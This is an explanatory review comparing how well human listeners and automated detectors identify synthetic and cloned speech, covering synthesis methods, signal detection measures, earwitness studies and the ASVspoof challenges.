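# How well people detect synthetic speech, compared with automated detectors

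## The task, the voices and the ways of scoring detection

Synthetic speech is speech that a machine has produced or altered. Some systems turn text into speech, and others change a recording of one speaker to sound like another. If the result sounds like a particular real person, it is a voice clone. Engineers call a genuine recording of a human speaker bona fide speech. People judge by ear whether a recording is real, while detectors are programs that score how likely it is to be synthetic. Both sometimes mistake synthetic speech for real speech, or real speech for synthetic. How people and detectors compare depends heavily on which systems made the fakes, what the listeners had to judge, and how the researchers scored the answers.

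### How machines make voices

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the standard text-to-speech pipeline. A linguistic front end converts written text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. An acoustic model then predicts how those sounds should unfold over time, usually as a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the voice has in each frequency band at each moment. Finally, a vocoder turns the chart into a sound wave.

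Voice conversion starts with a person's speech. One component extracts what the person says and another extracts the pitch. A conversion model combines both with a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that sums up how the target speaker sounds, and a vocoder turns the result into audio. The words and much of the delivery come from the original speaker, who can act, hesitate and answer questions.

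Cloning from a short sample usually combines elements of text-to-speech and voice conversion. The user supplies a text and a recording of the target, a speaker encoder condenses the recording into an embedding, and a model trained on many other speakers generates speech from the text in the target's voice. Voice conversion can also produce a clone, so the word "clone" describes how the output sounds, whatever method produced it.

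A good system from around 2019 typically paired a model such as Tacotron 2, which maps text to a spectrogram, with a neural vocoder such as WaveNet. To add a new voice, an engineer continued training the system on recordings of that speaker and kept a separate copy of the model for each person. These systems sometimes skipped or repeated words on long or awkward inputs. Speaker embeddings already made it possible to clone a voice from seconds of audio without retraining, but Sun and colleagues note that they captured prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and emotion poorly, and worked less well with short or noisy samples.

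Speech synthesizers today usually treat speech somewhat like text. A neural codec compresses audio into a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and can turn them back into audio. A language model learns to predict the next audio token as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word. *GRAFT* (2026) calls this the dominant paradigm and traces it to a system named VALL-E; most of its successors take a language model already trained on text and add the audio tokens to its vocabulary. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a codec that compresses audio sampled 44,100 times a second into 15 frames a second.

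With this design, a user can clone a voice by supplying a sample as part of a prompt. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) describes how one such system, CosyVoice2, does this. The language model receives the sample's transcript and matching speech tokens along with the new text, then generates speech tokens for the new text in the same manner of speaking. Those tokens preserve the words reliably but may lose the timbre, so a second module also receives a speaker embedding and generates the new spectrogram as a continuation of the sample's. Engineers call the method zero-shot because it involves no training on the target speaker. Background noise in the sample can carry over into the output, which is a defect in an audiobook but may help in a fake phone call, where people expect some hiss.

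Commercial products have made all this easy to get. In September 2026 ElevenLabs launched Eleven v4, which clones a voice from a ten-second recording and covers more than 90 languages, according to Webrazzi's *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026). Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) explain in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* that the company built it to interpret tone, pacing and emotion, and released a faster variant for live use. Google's Gemini 3.8 TTS requires 30 seconds of audio and a consent check before it clones a voice, but it can also create a voice from a written description, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*. A consent check only binds people who use the company's servers, but Clark and colleagues have published the ZONOS3-Mini model itself, which runs in real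 time on a laptop or smartphone. *X-VC* (2026) presents a zero-shot voice converter that works on speech as it streams in, which a live call requires.

The year of a study is therefore a poor guide to the age of the systems that made its voices. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) made its fakes with VITS, a model from 2021. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth in a series of public challenges for detectors, and its evaluation set included both the older synthesiser MaryTTS and zero-shot cloning systems. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) has the widest collection so far, with 138 systems from ten families, including codec language models and commercial services. The 2021 study it set out to repeat had used 13, all from the 2019 ASVspoof challenge. An average over such a mixture can hide the results for the systems that fraudsters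 would choose, because those may make up a small part of it.

### Three questions that studies often blur

Someone who answers the phone may want to know whether the voice is human, whether it belongs to the person the caller claims to be, or whether the call is honest. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, as a few hypothetical calls show.

| The call | Is the voice human? | Is it the claimed person? | Is the call honest? |
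|---|---|---|---|
| A daughter asks her father for money she needs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fraudster plays a clone of the daughter | No | No, but it sounds like her | No |
| A fraudster poses as a bank clerk in his own voice | Yes | No | No |
| A real colleague lies about an invoice | Yes | Yes | No |
| A patient who has lost her voice types into a clone of it | No | Yes | Yes |

The fraudster's clone in the second row causes most of the problems. Its maker wanted it to sound like the daughter, so a listener going by sound alone should say that it is her, but should answer "no" when asked whether the voice is human. Suppose an experimenter plays a genuine recording and a good clone of the same woman, asks whether the two are one speaker, and hears "yes". The listener has judged the likeness correctly. That answer should not be scored as a failure to detect a fake, because the listener was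 not asked whether either recording was fake.

Engineers keep the first two questions apart better than most. In one track of Wang and colleagues' challenge, systems only have to decide whether a recording is bona fide. The other track concerns automatic speaker verification, in which software checks a voice against a stored sample of the claimed person. Systems in that track have to reject both other people and fakes of the claimed person's voice.

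Whether a caller is honest is mostly separate from whether the voice is synthetic. Phone fraud is older than voice cloning, and synthetic voices have legitimate uses in accessibility tools and virtual assistants. Mai and colleagues describe a 2020 case in which a bank manager in Hong Kong took a call from a cloned voice that he believed was a company director he had spoken to before. The caller wanted transfers worth $35 million, and the manager had sent $400,000 when he realised something was wrong. People can become suspicious of a request without hearing anything odd in the voice, and they can hear something odd and blame the line. The rate at which people fall for scams and their scores in listening tests therefore measure different things, and neither can stand in for the other.

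### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a listener hears 100 fake clips and 100 real clips and calls each one "fake" or "real". The hit rate is the share of fake clips the listener calls fake. The false-alarm rate is the share of real clips the listener calls fake. Accuracy is the share of all 200 answers that are right.

Accuracy, the measure newspapers quote, has two weaknesses. It depends on the proportions of real and fake clips, a bias that *A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) points out for detectors. The main evaluation set of ASVspoof 5 holds 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes, so a program that always answered "fake" would be about 80% accurate on it. Accuracy also combines two separate things, the ability to hear a difference and the readiness to call a clip fake.

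Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists took up in the 1950s, distinguishes between how well a listener can tell real voices from fakes and how readily they answer "fake". *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) is a current introduction. Applied to voices, the theory assumes that each clip gives the listener a faint or strong impression of fakeness. Fakes give stronger impressions on average, but some real clips sound more suspicious than some fakes. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves along one line, one for real clips and one for fakes. The listener picks a point on that line, the criterion, and says "fake" to everything beyond it.

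Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Two proportions are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A proportion of 0.50 sits in the middle and gives 0; 0.84 gives about 1 and 0.16 about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the listener cannot tell the two kinds of clip apart at all. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point halfway between the curves:

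c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A listener with a negative c leans towards "fake", and one with a positive c leans towards "real". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) warn in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula, which reverses these meanings. The meanings also reverse if a study treats "real" as the answer to be detected, so it helps to check both conventions before comparing bias across papers.

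For example, listener A might flag 70 of 100 fake clips and 30 of 100 real ones, while listener B might flag 90 of the same fakes and 50 of the same real clips.

| | Listener A | Listener B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 50% |
| Accuracy, half the clips fake | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy, 5 clips in 100 fake | 70% | 52% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.52 | 0 |
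| Sensitivity d′ | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| Bias c | 0 | −0.64 |

Both are 70% accurate, but B separates fakes from real clips somewhat better and loses that advantage by calling too many clips fake. With the same ability and a neutral criterion, B would be right about 74% of the time. The row for 5 fakes in 100 uses the share that Wang and colleagues assume for their challenge. B's bias does more harm there, because nearly all the clips are real and B rejects half of them.

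I would not lean on the gap between 1.05 and 1.28 in a real study.

With 100 clips of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The calculation also assumes that both bell curves have the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect, and when it is false, d′ varies with the listener's bias, although it is meant to be independent of it. Yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to test the assumption. In a short test, a listener may also catch ten fakes out of ten, which gives a hit rate of 1 and an infinite z. The most common remedy is to replace that rate with 9.5 out of 10.

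### Curves, areas and equal errors

A listener who becomes more suspicious will have more hits and more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. An automated detector gives each recording a score, so researchers can plot the whole curve by varying the threshold. A listener who answers only "fake" or "real" provides one point. Confidence ratings provide more, so a six-step scale gives five points, because each boundary between steps can serve as a criterion.

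The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a random fake gets a higher fakeness score than a random real clip. It is also the expected share of correct answers when a listener hears one fake and one real clip and has to pick the fake. A bias towards answering "fake" doesn't help in this task. If the two bell curves have equal width, the area is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. This gives 77% for Listener A and 82% for Listener B. Listener A would therefore score 70% on single clips and 77% on pairs, so a paper that reports accuracy on pairs will make people look better at detection than one that reports accuracy on single clips.

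Detector papers more often report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects real speech as often as it accepts fake speech. A lower EER is better. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) still uses it as the primary measure.

 

Assuming equal widths, Listener A's EER would be 30% and Listener B's 26%. Researchers find the threshold for an EER afterwards, using the correct answers, whereas listeners have to settle on a criterion while the clips are playing. Comparing a detector's EER with people's raw accuracy therefore slightly favours the detector. The EER also treats both errors as equally bad and doesn't account for how common fakes are, so ASVspoof 5 ranked detectors by a detection cost function, which adds the two error rates after weighting them by how serious each error is considered and by the expected share of fakes.

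In the ASVspoof papers, a "miss" is a real recording that the detector rejects and a "false alarm" is a fake that it accepts. Listening studies that ask people to spot fakes use the terms the other way round. A false-alarm rate of 10% in an ASVspoof paper means that the detector accepted a tenth of the fakes, while in one of these listening studies it means that people judged a tenth of the real recordings to be fake.

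### What each kind of evidence can show

Earwitness and voice-recognition research tests whether people can recognise a human speaker they have heard before. It is relevant to judging who is speaking, and it shows how far people can trust the feeling that they know a voice. Most of it uses no synthetic speech, so it can't show whether people notice synthesis.

Detection challenges give many teams the same recordings and scoring rules, so their detectors can be compared. They can also test detectors on unseen generators, which are synthesis systems whose output was not in the training data. ASVspoof 5 used eight attacks (the challenge's term for ways of making fakes) for training, eight others for development and 16 more for evaluation. Results from such a challenge apply to the attacks tested, as of that date. Sun and colleagues warn of benchmark overfitting, where a detector learns quirks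 of a dataset that do not occur outside it.

In listening experiments, people do the same task as a detector, and small design choices matter. Mai and colleagues recruited 529 people and gave some of them 20 single clips, about half of them fake, and others 20 pairs in which a human and a machine spoke the same sentence. Participants could replay the clips but received no feedback on their answers. They rated their confidence on a ten-point scale, which the researchers converted into scores comparable with a detector's. All the voices in a language came from one speaker whom the participants were unlikely to know. This design is a good measure of what attentive, forewarned people can hear in a stranger's voice, but it tells us much less about how people would judge an unexpected phone call at work from someone who sounds like their mother.

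Müller and Choong gave up experimental control to get a larger sample. They ran a public web game that anyone could join, on any loudspeaker, and that told players after every clip whether it was real or fake. The game showed hard fakes more often than easy ones, based on other players' results, so an attack that people catch 90% of the time got roughly a quarter of the weight of one that they catch 60% of the time. This is a sensible way to gather data on hard cases, but the pooled accuracy on fakes reflects the game's mixture and would be higher if every attack appeared equally often.

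Researchers can also vary one condition at a time, such as whether the listener knows the speaker or whether the audio has passed through a phone line. If they assign people or clips to the conditions at random, a difference in d′ is good evidence that the condition caused it. Studies of unwarned listeners come closest to an actual scam call. But each person can usually be surprised only once, so researchers get one answer per listener and cannot calculate an individual d′. Without a comparison group that hears a real voice, they also cannot distinguish people who noticed the fake from people who distrust any unexpected caller.

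Reports of real incidents show that fraud with synthetic speech can work. Sun and colleagues cite a British energy company that lost $243,000 in 2019 to a fraud that used voice conversion to imitate its parent company's chief executive. These reports cannot show how often such fraud works, because nobody counts the failed calls, and victims who never learn that the voice was synthetic don't report it.

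## What earwitness and voice-recognition studies show about listeners

In 1935 a New Jersey court tried Bruno Hauptmann over the kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son. Lindbergh claimed that Hauptmann's voice matched the voice of a man he had heard say "Hey, doctor, over here, over here!" at the ransom handover three years earlier. The court had almost no experimental evidence on whether people can remember a voice for that long. According to the British Psychological Society, the case prompted Frances McGehee to begin testing this in 1937.

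Neither she nor later researchers used recordings of people trying to pass for somebody else. Much of this work helps police and courts decide how far to trust an earwitness, someone who heard an offender without seeing them.

### Remembering a stranger's voice

McGehee's listeners heard an unfamiliar speaker and later tried to pick that voice out of five male voices. *Long-term memory for unfamiliar voices* (Papcun, Kreiman and Davis, 1989) reports that they were correct 83% of the time after a day, 80.8% after a week, 68.5% after two weeks, 57% after a month and 13% after five months. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so after five months they did no better than chance.

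The evidence for a steady decline is weaker than it looks. McGehee didn't test the decline for statistical significance, and she used groups of different sizes without saying which group she tested at which delay. She also reported that on two occasions most of the students called out when they heard the repeated voice, which gave the answer to anyone who had forgotten it. Papcun and colleagues add that most later experiments found no significant decline over the first four weeks.

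McGehee's listeners knew that the right voice was among the five, which a real witness does not know. Papcun and colleagues removed that help by telling their 90 listeners that the voice might turn up in the test once, several times or not at all. Each listener first heard a young Californian man make a telephone survey call of about a minute and a half, recorded at his end with a good microphone. One, two or four weeks later, the listener heard ten men, including the original speaker in a new recording, make the same call, and judged each voice separately.

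| Delay | Recognised the right man (of 30) | False recognitions of other men (of 270) | Share of "heard before" answers that were right | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 20 | 16 | 56% | 2.0 |
| 2 weeks | 21 | 27 | 44% | 1.8 |
| 4 weeks | 17 | 25 | 40% | 1.5 |

The last two columns are calculated from the counts. A hit here means that the listener recognised the right man. Listeners falsely recognised only about 8% of the wrong voices, but they heard nine wrong voices for every right one, so more than half of their recognitions were mistaken.

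Papcun and colleagues had also asked other people to rate how easy each voice would be to remember. The ratings did not predict which voices listeners would recognise. Listeners identified the "easy" and "hard" voices equally often, 19 times out of 30 each, but those who had heard the "easy" voice made more false identifications (28 against 17).

People are worse at recognising voices when they don't expect a test. In England and Wales, government guidelines for a voice parade call for nine samples of about a minute each, one from the suspect and eight from other speakers (foils). In *Identifying unfamiliar voices*, Pautz, McDougall and colleagues (2023) had 271 people listen online to one side of a mock phone call, which the participants believed was part of a voice perception experiment. They then spent five minutes searching a grid of letters for names of fruit while background chatter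 played. They learned only afterwards that they would have to find the speaker among nine voices, and that he might not be there.

When the target speaker was in the voice parade, 38% of listeners chose him, 55% chose one of the foils and 7% said he was absent. Guessing among the ten possible answers would be right 10% of the time, so listeners had clearly remembered something about his voice. When he was absent, 85% still chose somebody. Both patterns appeared again in a second experiment with six voices instead of nine. I think listeners choose the best match on offer, which works reasonably well if the target is present but very badly if he isn't.

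Pautz and colleagues also estimate listeners' sensitivity (d′) at 1.15, 0.79 and 1.28 for parade samples of 15, 30 and 60 seconds, with margins so wide that the three don't clearly differ. They left out wrong picks from parades that contained the speaker, and scaled down false alarms from parades without the speaker to allow for the number of voices. So a d′ from a voice parade is not on the same scale as one from a test in which people call single clips real or fake.

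*Learning Unfamiliar Voices* (Legge, Grosmann and Pieper, 1984) used a much easier test. Students heard a series of women reading from Grimm's fairy tales, and later heard pairs of voices, one from the series and one new, and said which was familiar. After a series of 20 voices, the best group, which had heard each voice for about a minute, was right 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Groups that had heard each voice for about five seconds did no better than chance. With only five voices to learn, the best group reached 86.7%. If the usual assumptions hold, 70% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7 and 86.7% to about 1.6.

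Legge and colleagues found no significant difference between students' voice recognition after 15 minutes and after ten days, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in learning a new voice. Students recognized faces far more easily, picking the right one 98.5% of the time after seeing 20 photographs for six seconds each. However, the test photographs were identical to the ones they had studied, whereas the speakers in the voice test read a new passage.

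### When the voice changes between hearing and test

A landline carries roughly the frequencies from 340 to 3,700 hertz and distorts some of those. McDougall, Nolan and Hudson, in *Telephone transmission and earwitnesses*, isolated the effect of the phone line by using conversations that researchers had recorded simultaneously in the studio and at the far end of the line, so both versions contained the same speech. Each of 100 listeners heard one of five target voices and returned a week later to hear a parade of nine voices, which the researchers had chosen for their similarity.

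Of the 25 listeners who heard studio recordings both times, 19 (76%) identified the right man, compared with 16 of 25 (64%) who heard telephone recordings both times. When listeners heard a studio recording first and then a telephone parade, 15 of 25 (60%) identified him. When they heard a telephone recording first and then a studio parade, 8 of 25 (32%) did. The one-person difference between 16 and 15 is not meaningful. The drop from 19 to 8 is too large to attribute to chance, though with groups this small the true rates could be well above or below these.

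An earlier experiment by the same three researchers, in which people rated how similar two voices sounded, may explain part of this. Different speakers sounded more alike over the telephone. Two clips of the same man sounded less alike when only one came over the telephone than when both were studio quality. That explains why a mismatch does some harm, but not why one direction is so much worse than the other. Perhaps a listener who has only heard a voice on the phone cannot fill in the missing frequencies, while one who knows the full voice can cope with their loss.

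Other telephone studies had different results, according to a review by McDougall and colleagues. Kerstholt and colleagues (2006) tested people three and eight weeks after they had heard a voice and found no difference between telephone and direct recordings, but they used only one target speaker and did not measure how similar the voices in the parade were. Rathborn, Bull and Clifford (1981) did find a loss. Listeners averaged 3.9 out of 6 when both stages used direct recordings, and between 2.5 and 2.7 when at least one stage used a telephone. But the parade contained three men and three women, so anyone who remembered the speaker's sex had only three voices to consider. Yarmey (2003) found poor identification either way, with slightly better results for telephone presentation. Öhman, Eriksson and Granhag (2010) found no significant effect of mobile phones, but recognition was very poor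 overall. If few listeners recognise a voice even on a good recording, a telephone can't reduce accuracy much, so I would give the null results less weight than the controlled comparison. I would still not assume that the 32% figure applies in other conditions.

The speaker's emotional tone also affects recognition. Saslove and Yarmey (1980) played people an 11-second sample of a voice and asked them to pick it out from five. People tested a day later did about as well as those tested immediately. But identification was worse when the tone changed between the first hearing and the line-up, as Read and Craik (1995) also found. Someone who knows a colleague only from calm meetings and then hears a frightened voice on the phone faces a change in both tone and channel, and none of these experiments tested both changes together.

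### How far confidence helps

Listeners in Papcun and colleagues' experiment rated how sure they were of each answer, and surer answers were more often right, whether the answer was "heard before" or "not heard before". Pautz and colleagues found a link between confidence and accuracy only among people who heard 60-second samples in the parade, not among those who heard 15- or 30-second samples. They describe earlier research as similarly mixed, with results ranging from no relationship to a significant one.

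Differences in design may explain some of this. Papcun's listeners knew they would have to recognise the voice, and each rated ten voices, so their ratings include many easy rejections. Pautz's participants did not expect to have to make a choice, and each made only one and rated it once.

More worryingly, some conditions make people less accurate without making them less sure. Listeners in McDougall and colleagues' experiment were more confident about the speakers who were easier to identify, but their confidence did not vary with the telephone conditions, even though accuracy varied between 76% and 32%. They seem to have noticed when a voice was ordinary, but not how the telephone line affected their accuracy. Pautz and colleagues note that a witness's confidence nonetheless sways mock jurors.

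### Friends, relatives and housemates

Legge and colleagues recruited acquaintances as speakers. The experimenters named every familiar voice correctly from the shortest clips, which lasted about five seconds. Students who had first heard the same voices in clips of that length could not pick them out 15 minutes later.

PsyPost's *Machines have nothing on mum when it comes to listening* (2015) describes a study by Julien Plante-Hébert of the University of Montreal. He played Canadian French speakers ten male voices and asked which one they knew. Listeners recognized the voice of a close friend or relative more than 99% of the time from just the words "merci beaucoup."

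That figure comes from a task with one well-known voice among strangers, and harder tasks bring more errors. Foulkes and Barron (2000), in *Telephone speaker recognition amongst members of a close social network*, tested male university friends who had lived together for two years. Ten of the friends and two men from outside the group left the same scripted message on an answering machine from a mobile phone. The friends tried to name the speakers from clips of eight to ten seconds, and their accuracy varied widely. They consistently mistook several speakers for others, and one listener failed to recognise his own voice. They also sometimes mistook each of the outsiders for a member of the group.

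Because every speaker used the same script, listeners could not rely on word choice, as friends normally can. They most reliably named speakers who had strong regional accents or other peculiarities, or an average pitch well above or below the rest. Men with mid-range pitch were harder to identify. Even people who have lived with someone for two years may therefore find his voice difficult to recognize if it is unremarkable.

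Yarmey and colleagues (2001) varied how well listeners knew the speaker. The 68 speakers named people who knew them and sorted those people into three groups: immediate family and best friends, co-workers and team-mates, and people such as neighbours they talked to for a few minutes a week. Clips ran from a single "hello" to two minutes of spontaneous speech. Listeners did better when they knew the speaker well and when clips were longer, and much worse when the speaker whispered. They also often thought a voice belonged to someone they knew when it was someone else's.

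*The Ability of Listeners to Identify Voices* (Ladefoged and Ladefoged, 1980) tested one listener, who tried to identify 29 people he knew among 52 voices. One listener's results don't show how well people in general identify voices, but the design separates cues that usually occur together. Besides ordinary clips of three lengths, the listener heard filtered versions that conveyed only prosody, and versions in which one person had re-recorded everybody's samples. The re-recordings keep the words but remove the original speaker's voice, much as voice conversion does.

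People are considerably less accurate at matching two unfamiliar voices than at recognising someone they know. Drawing on psychology, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) explains that people use long-term memory to recognise a known voice, but compare bundles of acoustic features, such as pitch, to match unfamiliar ones.

Familiarity with a speaker matters because a person's voice varies. A daughter's voice changes when she is tired, reading aloud or talking to a dog, and her father has heard all of that, so a new clip is likely to resemble something he remembers. A stranger has only the other clip to compare it with, and may take an ordinary change of pitch as a sign of a second speaker. Lavan, Burston and Garrido (2019) are among those who have shown this by asking people to sort recordings by speaker. Listeners who know the speakers end up with about the right number of groups. Listeners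 who don't know them make several groups too many, because they mistake variation in one person's voice for different speakers.

Tang and Groh's data show the same error on a large scale. Their 1,290 listeners gave almost 125,000 judgments on pairs of clips from 100 public figures, and in nearly four fifths of cases did not correctly pick the speaker's name from a list. They answered "same person" for 91% of pairs taken from a single recording, 69% of pairs from two genuine recordings of one person, and 26% of pairs from two people of the same sex with similar accents and ages. The last two rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.1.

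Listeners may also judge a voice by how much it differs from an internal average of the voices they have heard. That would fit the trouble that the friends in Foulkes and Barron's study had recognizing men with mid-range pitch. Papcun and colleagues proposed a related model to explain why people tend to say they have heard certain voices before, whoever the real target was.

### People against speaker-recognition software

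In the early 1980s, software did not seriously rival human listeners at identifying people by their speech. *Perceptual identification of voices under normal, stress and disguise speaking conditions* (Hollien, Majewski and Doherty, 1982) cites a number of authors who considered a human listener the most accurate "system" available.

By the late 1990s, human listeners and speaker-recognition algorithms performed equally well in at least one test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly evaluated these algorithms, and in *Human vs. Machine Speaker Identification with Telephone Speech*, Schmidt-Nielsen and Crystal gave human panels the same telephone conversations under similar rules. On three-second samples where each speaker had used the same telephone number throughout, the panels and the best algorithm both had an equal error rate of 8%. The panels beat the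 typical algorithm. A single listener would probably have done worse than a panel, because combining several people's answers cancels some of their individual mistakes.

Software has since become much better than people at recognising strangers' voices. The four best of the eleven models that Tang and Groh examined have equal error rates below 2% when scored against the speakers' true identities. Their listeners, given pairs of genuine recordings, judged the same person to be two different people 31% of the time and two different people to be the same person 26% of the time. Comparing equal error rates with raw answers slightly favours the models, but not by enough to explain a gap this large. Most of the listeners did not know the speakers, though, so we can't infer from this how well a mother would recognise her son's voice.

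A model that identifies people better than listeners do may still differ from them on which voices sound alike. Tang and Groh tested how well each model's similarity scores predicted the share of listeners who would answer "same person". The best model explained 61% of the variation it could have explained, given how much listeners differ among themselves. One model with a 12% error rate on true identities predicted listeners' answers as well as the models with error rates below 2%. Tang and Groh conclude that software banks use to check callers' voices may well accept a clone that a human listener would hear as somebody else, so a model trained on listeners' judgments could serve as a second check.

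### What carries over to cloned voices

In a voice parade, the foils are people who happen to sound like the suspect. McDougall and colleagues chose the nine most similar of 15 speakers, and a quarter of their listeners failed even with clean recordings. Someone cloning a voice has a much better way to match it, because they start with a recording of the target. If ordinary resemblance produces this many errors, deliberate copying should produce more, at least among people who barely know the voice.

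Knowing a voice well can help a listener detect a clone, but it can also make a good clone more convincing. Listeners can compare the clone with their detailed memory of the voice and notice where a poor one differs. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) found that followers of online content creators often recognised a creator's cloned voice and remarked on how it differed from the original. But fraudsters also want listeners to recognise the voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports that voice clones can now sound as real as recordings of people. As clones improve, a parent who recognises their daughter's voice on a fraudulent call has more reason to believe it.

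Tang and Groh asked listeners whether two recordings were of the same person, not whether either was fake. Listeners matched a clone with a genuine recording of its source 59% of the time. The remaining 41% is not a detection rate, because listeners also rejected 31% of the pairs in which both recordings were genuine and of the same person. The clone raised the rejection rate by only ten percentage points.

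A phone call also differs from a parade because the caller says who she is, so the listener only has to accept or reject one name instead of choosing among voices. Pautz and colleagues found that listeners picked somebody in 85% of parades without the speaker, but we can't tell from their experiments whether people would be more or less ready to accept a single named caller. In Foulkes and Barron's test, two outsiders sometimes passed for a housemate of two years, even though they were reading a script and had no reason to imitate anyone.

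## What the ASVspoof challenges show about automated detectors

Software that checks callers' identities by voice can mistake a cloned voice for the real customer's. Researchers who build such software held a session on the problem at the 2013 Interspeech conference and launched the ASVspoof challenges in 2015. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, and "spoof" is the engineers' word for a fake that imitates a particular person. In each edition, teams build their detectors without seeing the labels of the test recordings.

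### From a recording to a verdict

A detector receives a recording as a list of numbers, usually 16,000 per second, and has to reduce it to one score. Older detectors first measured features that engineers had chosen and then passed them to a classifier. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical example, which the organisers supplied as a baseline for other teams to beat. This detector cuts the recording into 20-millisecond slices, each overlapping the next by half, and measures the energy at each frequency in each slice. It condenses those measurements into 20 numbers per slice, called linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs), and adds 40 more that describe how the 20 change over time. A four-second clip becomes a table of about 400 rows and 60 columns.

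The classifier consists of two statistical models, one of genuine speech and one of fakes. Each is a mixture of 512 bell curves that describes where the rows of such a table usually fall. For a new recording, the detector calculates how probable the rows are under each model and takes the logarithm of the ratio. This log-likelihood ratio is positive if the recording fits the model of genuine speech better and negative if it fits the other model better. Sun and colleagues describe detectors of this type as light and easy to interpret, but poor at catching fakes from synthesis methods missing from the training data.

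Neural networks can learn from recordings which features distinguish fake speech from genuine speech. AASIST, a widely used example from 2022, takes four seconds of raw sound, and its first layers turn them into a map of time against frequency. It then treats stretches of time and bands of frequency as points in a network, and learns how much each point should influence every other. This lets it connect, for instance, an oddity in one frequency band with an abrupt change at a particular moment. A last layer produces the score. Training adjusts AASIST's roughly 300,000 parameters until the scores separate the genuine recordings from the fakes.

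Most of the best detectors now start from a speech model trained on huge amounts of unlabelled speech. One such model, wav2vec 2.0, learns by identifying what belongs in hidden stretches of a recording. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, build on a related 24-layer model that represents each brief moment of a recording as 1,024 numbers. A pooling layer gives some moments more weight than others and combines them all into one summary, which a small classifier turns into a probability that the speech is fake. Lin and colleagues then train all the parts together on labelled real and fake speech. Their detector has 590 million parameters, about 2,000 times as many as AASIST.

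Engineers also combine these parts, for example by placing AASIST on top of wav2vec 2.0, and they often average the scores of several detectors. In every case the output is a number, and someone has to choose the threshold that separates "real" from "fake".

### The first four editions, 2015 to 2021

The 2015 challenge covered text-to-speech and voice conversion, with fakes from ten generators. The 2017 challenge covered replay attacks, in which a fraudster records the victim and plays the recording to the microphone. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) describes the audio up to that point as high-quality and relatively free of noise, compression and transmission effects. Each edition had its own recordings and rules, so a lower error rate in a later year doesn't by itself mean detectors improved. The gap between the baselines and the best entries within one edition is more informative.

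In 2019 the organisers ran separate contests for synthetic speech and for replay. They made the synthetic speech with 17 generators, including neural systems such as Tacotron and WaveNet. Teams received fakes from six generators for training and development, and the test used the other eleven plus two of the six. All the genuine speech came from people reading sentences aloud in a room with almost no echo. The two baselines had equal error rates (EERs) of 9.57% and 8.09%. The best entry, which combined seven neural networks, reached 0.22%. The five best single-detector entries had EERs between 4% and 7%, so combining detectors helped a great deal.

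Nautsch and colleagues were surprised to find that the leading entries caught fakes from wholly unfamiliar generators about as well as fakes from familiar ones. One voice-conversion system caused most of the errors, although it shared a component with a generator in the training data. The leading detectors had apparently learned to recognise something narrower than machine-made speech in general.

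The replay contest showed even more clearly that a low error rate in a challenge may not carry over to real conditions. The ranking used simulated replays, on which the winning entry had an EER of 0.39%. On real replays, which the organisers had recorded at three sites and left out of the ranking, its EER was 30.74%. The EER of one simple baseline rose only from 11.04% to 12.73%. The winner had learned the simulation very well but was much worse than this baseline at detecting real replays.

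The 2021 edition added fakes from a 2020 voice-conversion competition, phone transmission, compression and a separate task for the kind of fakes people post online. In *Speech DF Arena*, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) ran published detectors without retraining them. The EER of AASIST, which was trained on the 2019 data, rose from 0.82% on the 2019 test to 11.46% on the 2021 test of speech sent over phone systems and 21.07% on the 2021 test of online fakes.

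These scores are now history, and a result of 0.22% from 2019 says little about a cloned voice in 2026.

### ASVspoof 5

The fifth edition, in 2024, replaced the studio recordings with speech from almost 2,000 volunteers, each with their own microphone and room, up from about 100 speakers in earlier editions. No speaker appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets. The organisers cut the silence from the beginning and end of the test recordings so that detectors could not rely on its length. They also compressed part of the test audio or passed it through a simulated phone connection.

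The eight training attacks listed by Wang and colleagues are versions of only four text-to-speech systems, and none uses voice conversion. The 16 test attacks include voice conversion, as well as the zero-shot systems and MaryTTS, which builds sentences by joining recorded fragments. Seven of the 16 also add processing designed to mislead detectors or speaker verification. This processing generally makes the fakes harder to catch, though the effect is much smaller for detectors built on pre-trained models.

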